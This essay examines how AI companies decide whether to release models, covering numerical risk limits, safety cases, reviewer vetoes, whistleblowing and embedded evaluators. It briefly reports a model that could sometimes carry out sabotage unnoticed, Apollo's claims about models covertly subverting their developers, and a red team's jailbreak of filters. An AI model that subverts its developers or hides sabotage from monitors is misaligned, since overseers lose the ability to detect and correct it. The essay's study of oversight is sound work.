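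The British approach has a middle band between the two limits, where a plant's operator has to keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. This would help Dana and Emil, the imaginary members of OpenAI's advisory group who read "sufficiently minimize" differently. Dana could demand another month of work if the risk was in the middle band and the work was worth the cost, and Emil could say that the safeguards were already sufficient if the risk was below the lower limit.

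AI companies have mostly avoided such numbers. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 of them promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but they were allowed to define these by capabilities instead of risk. Koessler and colleagues propose connecting the two. A company would first set a risk limit, such as the most percentage points a model may add to the chance of a certain amount of cybercrime damage. It would then map how a model could lead to that harm and work out what ability would push the risk over the limit. That ability would become the capability threshold, and evaluators would test for it as they do now.

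Suppose the limit is an extra 0.01 percentage points on the yearly chance of a successful biological attack. If two groups a year seriously attempt one, and each has a 0.01% chance of success without the model, the model can raise each group's chance to at most 0.015%, so the threshold should be set at a 50% increase. If 20 groups attempt an attack each year, the model can raise each group's chance by only 5%, to 0.0105%. The number of attackers was one of the figures on which the cybersecurity experts in Murray's study differed most, so people at a company could agree on the limit and still disagree about where to set the threshold.

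#### From a yearly limit to a limit per model

Before a company can use an industry-wide limit to decide on a release, the limit has to be converted into one for each model. If *L* is the yearly limit for the industry, *c* the number of companies and *m* the number of models each company has on the market, each model's equal share is *L*/(*c* × *m*).

Suppose a government would accept a 0.1% chance per year of an AI-assisted attack that kills at least 1,000 people, and five companies each offer ten models. Split equally, that limit allows 0.02% per company and 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000, per model. Five of the six colleagues in the invented example would have accepted 0.1% for a single release. If all 50 models carried that much risk, the chance of at least one such attack would be almost 5% a year.

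This calculation assumes that each model adds a separate risk. If the 50 models were perfect substitutes, attackers would gain nothing from having more than one, so each model could carry a 0.1% risk when judged alone without raising the total above 0.1%. The fair limit per model is therefore between 0.002% and 0.1%. A company has an obvious reason to choose the assumption that allows it 50 times as much risk, which is an argument for letting the regulator choose.

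#### What a limit settles

A numerical limit would settle the dispute between Liam, who would accept 0.01%, and Mei, who would accept 0.1%. Both could apply it even if they still disliked it. Koessler and colleagues add that fixing the limit early prevents motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. They think regulators are the most legitimate people to set it, because doing so means weighing harms against benefits for everybody.

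It would not settle the dispute between Kavya, who put the risk at 0.3%, and Ines, who put it at 0.04%. It also would not settle the burden of proof unless the rule stated which figure to compare with the limit. Ines and Mei both gave a best guess of 0.04% and a range that reached 0.2%. With a limit of 0.1%, the company could release the model if the rule used their best guess, but not if it used the top of their range.

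The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act, partly settles the standard. For each severe risk, a signatory normally has to define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and may add estimates of risk. It must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and it may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin for the uncertainty in its tests and safeguards, a requirement Mei could cite against Ines. But each company chooses its own tiers and margin, so two signatories could comply fully and accept very different risks.

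The main problem with numerical limits is that nobody can check the estimates. Even if no attack happened, showing with 95% confidence that the average risk was below 1 in 50,000 per model per year would take about 150,000 model-years, or 3,000 years with 50 models on the market. Aviation engineers avoid this problem by measuring how often individual parts fail and combining the results, but a chatbot's safeguards have no stable failure rate when attackers are looking for ways past them.

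Koessler and colleagues warn that a strict limit could also encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. The NASA managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 would have satisfied almost any limit. For these reasons, the three researchers want risk limits to inform decisions, but want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds until the estimates improve. That seems right for now, though it means that companies should be least willing to rely solely on the risk estimate, which is the number most likely to settle a disagreement about how much risk to accept.

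### Safety cases

In a safety case, the developer states a claim, sets out the argument for it, and attaches the evidence. A good one also records reasons the argument might fail and what the developer has done about them. Here is part of a safety case for the model in the invented example, assuming the company has chosen a limit of 0.1%.

| Part | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Claim | Releasing this model with the second filter adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the chance of an attack within a year that kills at least 1,000 people |
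| Argument | Very few novices can get past both filters, and those who do will still lack laboratory skill |
| Evidence | Results of attempts to beat the filters; results of the laboratory trial |
| Doubts | Kavya's team found a jailbreak in a week; both filters might miss the same requests; the trial didn't include trained biologists |

To write the claim, the authors had to decide which harm they meant, what period it covered, what to compare it with, and how much of it they would accept. Noor, who first counted the danger from every chatbot on the market, would have noticed her mistake as soon as she read the words "releasing this model adds". Jonas, who thinks the second filter is optional because rival chatbots give similar help, would have to state that reason in the argument, where others could challenge it. None of this happens if the authors write only that the model is "acceptably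 safe".

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) builds on the same idea. Apollo, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, proposes that outside assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. It has begun doing this at OpenAI. As quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims about "subversion", which means a model covertly working against its developer:

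- Training did not incentivize subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The claim about internal use is the easiest to test, because one confirmed attempt would refute it. The claim about evaluations depends on what counts as "strong", so two assessors could see the same results and disagree about it. OpenAI's own tests already gave some reason to doubt the claim about detection, because Astra could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed when told to hide its actions.

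An argument that needs several claims to be true is weaker than any one of them. If an assessor was 95% sure of each of Apollo's four claims, and the doubts were independent, the chance that all four were true would be 81%. To be 95% sure of all four, the assessor would need to be almost 99% sure of each. The four claims also don't specify how much risk would remain if they were all true, so OpenAI would still need a higher-level claim that defines "safe enough".

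Safety cases mainly shift the burden of proof to the developer, who has to supply the evidence. If one had been required before the Challenger launch, Thiokol would have needed evidence that the O-rings would seal in the cold, instead of Boisjoly having to prove that they would fail.

A safety case can still be a formality. Britain's Royal Air Force had one for its Nimrod patrol aircraft when a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing the document had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had missed the hazard that caused the fire. An AI company that has already announced a launch date could easily make the same mistake, since its staff would start from the conclusion that the model is safe.

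Larsen, Lifland and Westover of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, also consider a promise to write a viable safety case easier to game than a limit on a concrete measurement. They make this comparison in passing in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), but it is fair. The best protection is probably to give the list of doubts to somebody who gains nothing from the launch and let that person decide when the company has answered each one.

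### Who can block a release

Companies can also leave the standard vague and choose carefully who applies it. The people who examine the evidence most closely currently can't stop a release at either Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic's stress-testing team has no vote, and OpenAI's leaders can overrule the Safety Advisory Group. Giving such reviewers a veto would change release decisions a great deal.

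Suppose five reviewers work independently, and each objects to 60% of unsafe releases and 10% of safe ones.

| Rule | Unsafe releases blocked | Safe releases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 60% | 10% |
| Three of the five must object | 68% | 1% |
| Any of the five can block | 99% | 41% |

If one release in twenty is unsafe, the veto is better than the majority vote whenever an unsafe release does more than about 25 times as much harm as a needless delay. A release that led to a mass-casualty attack would easily meet that condition. But a company whose reviewers blocked two in five safe releases would soon press them to object less often, or appoint more agreeable ones. Real reviewers also share test results and a workplace culture, so five of them are less likely to catch one another's mistakes than the table suggests.

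A veto also determines whose risk tolerance counts. If any of the six colleagues could block the release, the company's limit would in effect be Liam's 0.01%, even though no one else agrees with it. Under a majority vote, it would be 0.1%. By choosing a voting rule, the company would also set its risk tolerance and burden of proof, possibly without noticing.

After losing the shuttle Columbia, NASA tried something between a veto and advice. In June 2006, its chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no-go" for the next launch of the shuttle Discovery because they were worried about foam coming off the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and NASA made the disagreement public. The two officials did not appeal, since the crew could shelter at the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Everyone could therefore see that the dispute was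 mostly about whether to accept the risk of losing the vehicle, which was Griffin's decision to make. Discovery returned safely, though that doesn't show he was right. This process was still a great improvement on 1986, when senior officials never learned that Thiokol's engineers had objected to launching Challenger.

AI companies record some of their internal disagreements, but the public seldom learns whether anyone objected or why. A company could publish the number of objections and the reason for each without naming anyone. However, reviewers may object less often if they expect their objections to appear in the news or in court.

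#### When an employee thinks the company has it wrong

Reporting channels matter most when an employee wants to question a decision by the person who can overrule everyone else. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy let staff report possible breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. That works for reporting a colleague's breach, but less well for a complaint about the officer's own judgement.

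California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, also requires them to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It forbids retaliation against employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. This protection clearly covers evaluators but may not cover engineers who work on product features, although other California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation.

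An employee who thought OpenAI had misread its safeguards clause for GPT-5.3-Codex could probably have used these protections, because the dispute was about whether the company had broken its framework. Liam would be in a weaker position because he agrees with Mei about the size of the risk and only thinks the company should accept less of it, which is hard to report as a violation.

### Outside assessors

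Outside evaluators used to see most models only at the end of development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model could do serious damage inside the company before release. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and habits, which nobody can test by prompting the finished model.

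In October 2026, Anthropic started giving METR what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety decisions, so it wants evaluators to see the material and report reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their findings. Anthropic had kept a veto over METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey.

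OpenAI followed in November with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, set out its conditions in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
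|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | In its November report, how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Whether models subvert their developers, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
| What the company can keep out | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
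| What the assessor can reveal about this | Whether its findings depended on redacted evidence | How redactions affect its conclusions | Whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

These terms are better than the ones OpenAI described a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said the company reviewed and approved assessors' publications, and its sample contract required written approval before an assessor published anything. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the new agreement. However, OpenAI still wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

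The access falls short of what Altman promised in September, when he also used the phrase "employee-like". Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff take part and decides whether they get anything beyond the agreed material. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

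Under one of its conditions, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This matters particularly for finding private theories. If an engineer and an evaluator told Apollo that they understood "sufficiently minimize" in opposite ways, Apollo couldn't independently establish what either believed, so it could publish the disagreement only if OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited the conclusions.

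Redactions can also leave readers with a conclusion but little evidence to judge it by. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could share its main conclusions freely and listed what it had and hadn't been able to discuss. The several companies reviewed in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had also approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

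METR and Anthropic's researchers remained significantly uncertain even after seeing the evidence, because much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can correct an estimate that depends on wishful thinking or a badly worded survey, but they can't supply evidence that doesn't exist.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, which METR acknowledges, and because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. Gyges's objection is sound with respect to power. METR has no right to stop a release, so it can't decide how much risk Anthropic accepts or who has to prove what.

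Its record is better on the other two mismatches. METR publicly rejected the survey evidence for Opus 4.6 and challenged Anthropic's choice of threshold. Transluce can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its unredacted report. The committee can overrule OpenAI's managers if it chooses to.

### A shared yardstick

All these methods would be easier if companies could agree on how capable a model is. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers compare models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's figures as a starting point.

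A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

If a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called *loss*, and measure it after *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text.

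Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone". A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures in return and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Kaplan objected that a limit based on loss would give companies a reason to get more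 out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment difficulties, and that they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

A limit on pretraining loss could miss large gains in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to the end of 2025.

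Ivanov estimated the size of this gap for models whose weights anyone can download in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress.

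Comparisons between companies need care too, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and each needs 1,000 bits to encode it. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the first uses 4 bits per token and has a perplexity of 2⁴, or 16, while the second uses 5 bits per token and has a perplexity of 2⁵, or 32. Measuring bits per character on a shared set of texts would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble such a set fairly easily.

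Larsen and colleagues are more worried about deliberate cheating. A company could train a model never to produce the letter Z, which would give it infinite perplexity on ordinary text but leave it extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might miss subtler ones or be unsure what counts as cheating. Companies could also save up better training methods during a pause and use them all at once when it ended. Larsen and colleagues still support a cap as one of several measures, because it would provide some extra time and could improve with practice. The weaknesses Pachocki himself listed include that the proposal neglects later training and that companies are difficult to compare.

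A cap on perplexity would be a clearer threshold than most of the phrases in today's frameworks, since two people with the same test texts would get the same number. But they could infer little about danger from that number, because nobody has shown which perplexity goes with which harmful ability. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls Altman and Brockman's essay a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on a proposal to stop at a measurable point, but Downes has identified its main weakness. Developers would stop until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, and they have not agreed on what the milestone is or who would decide that they had reached it.
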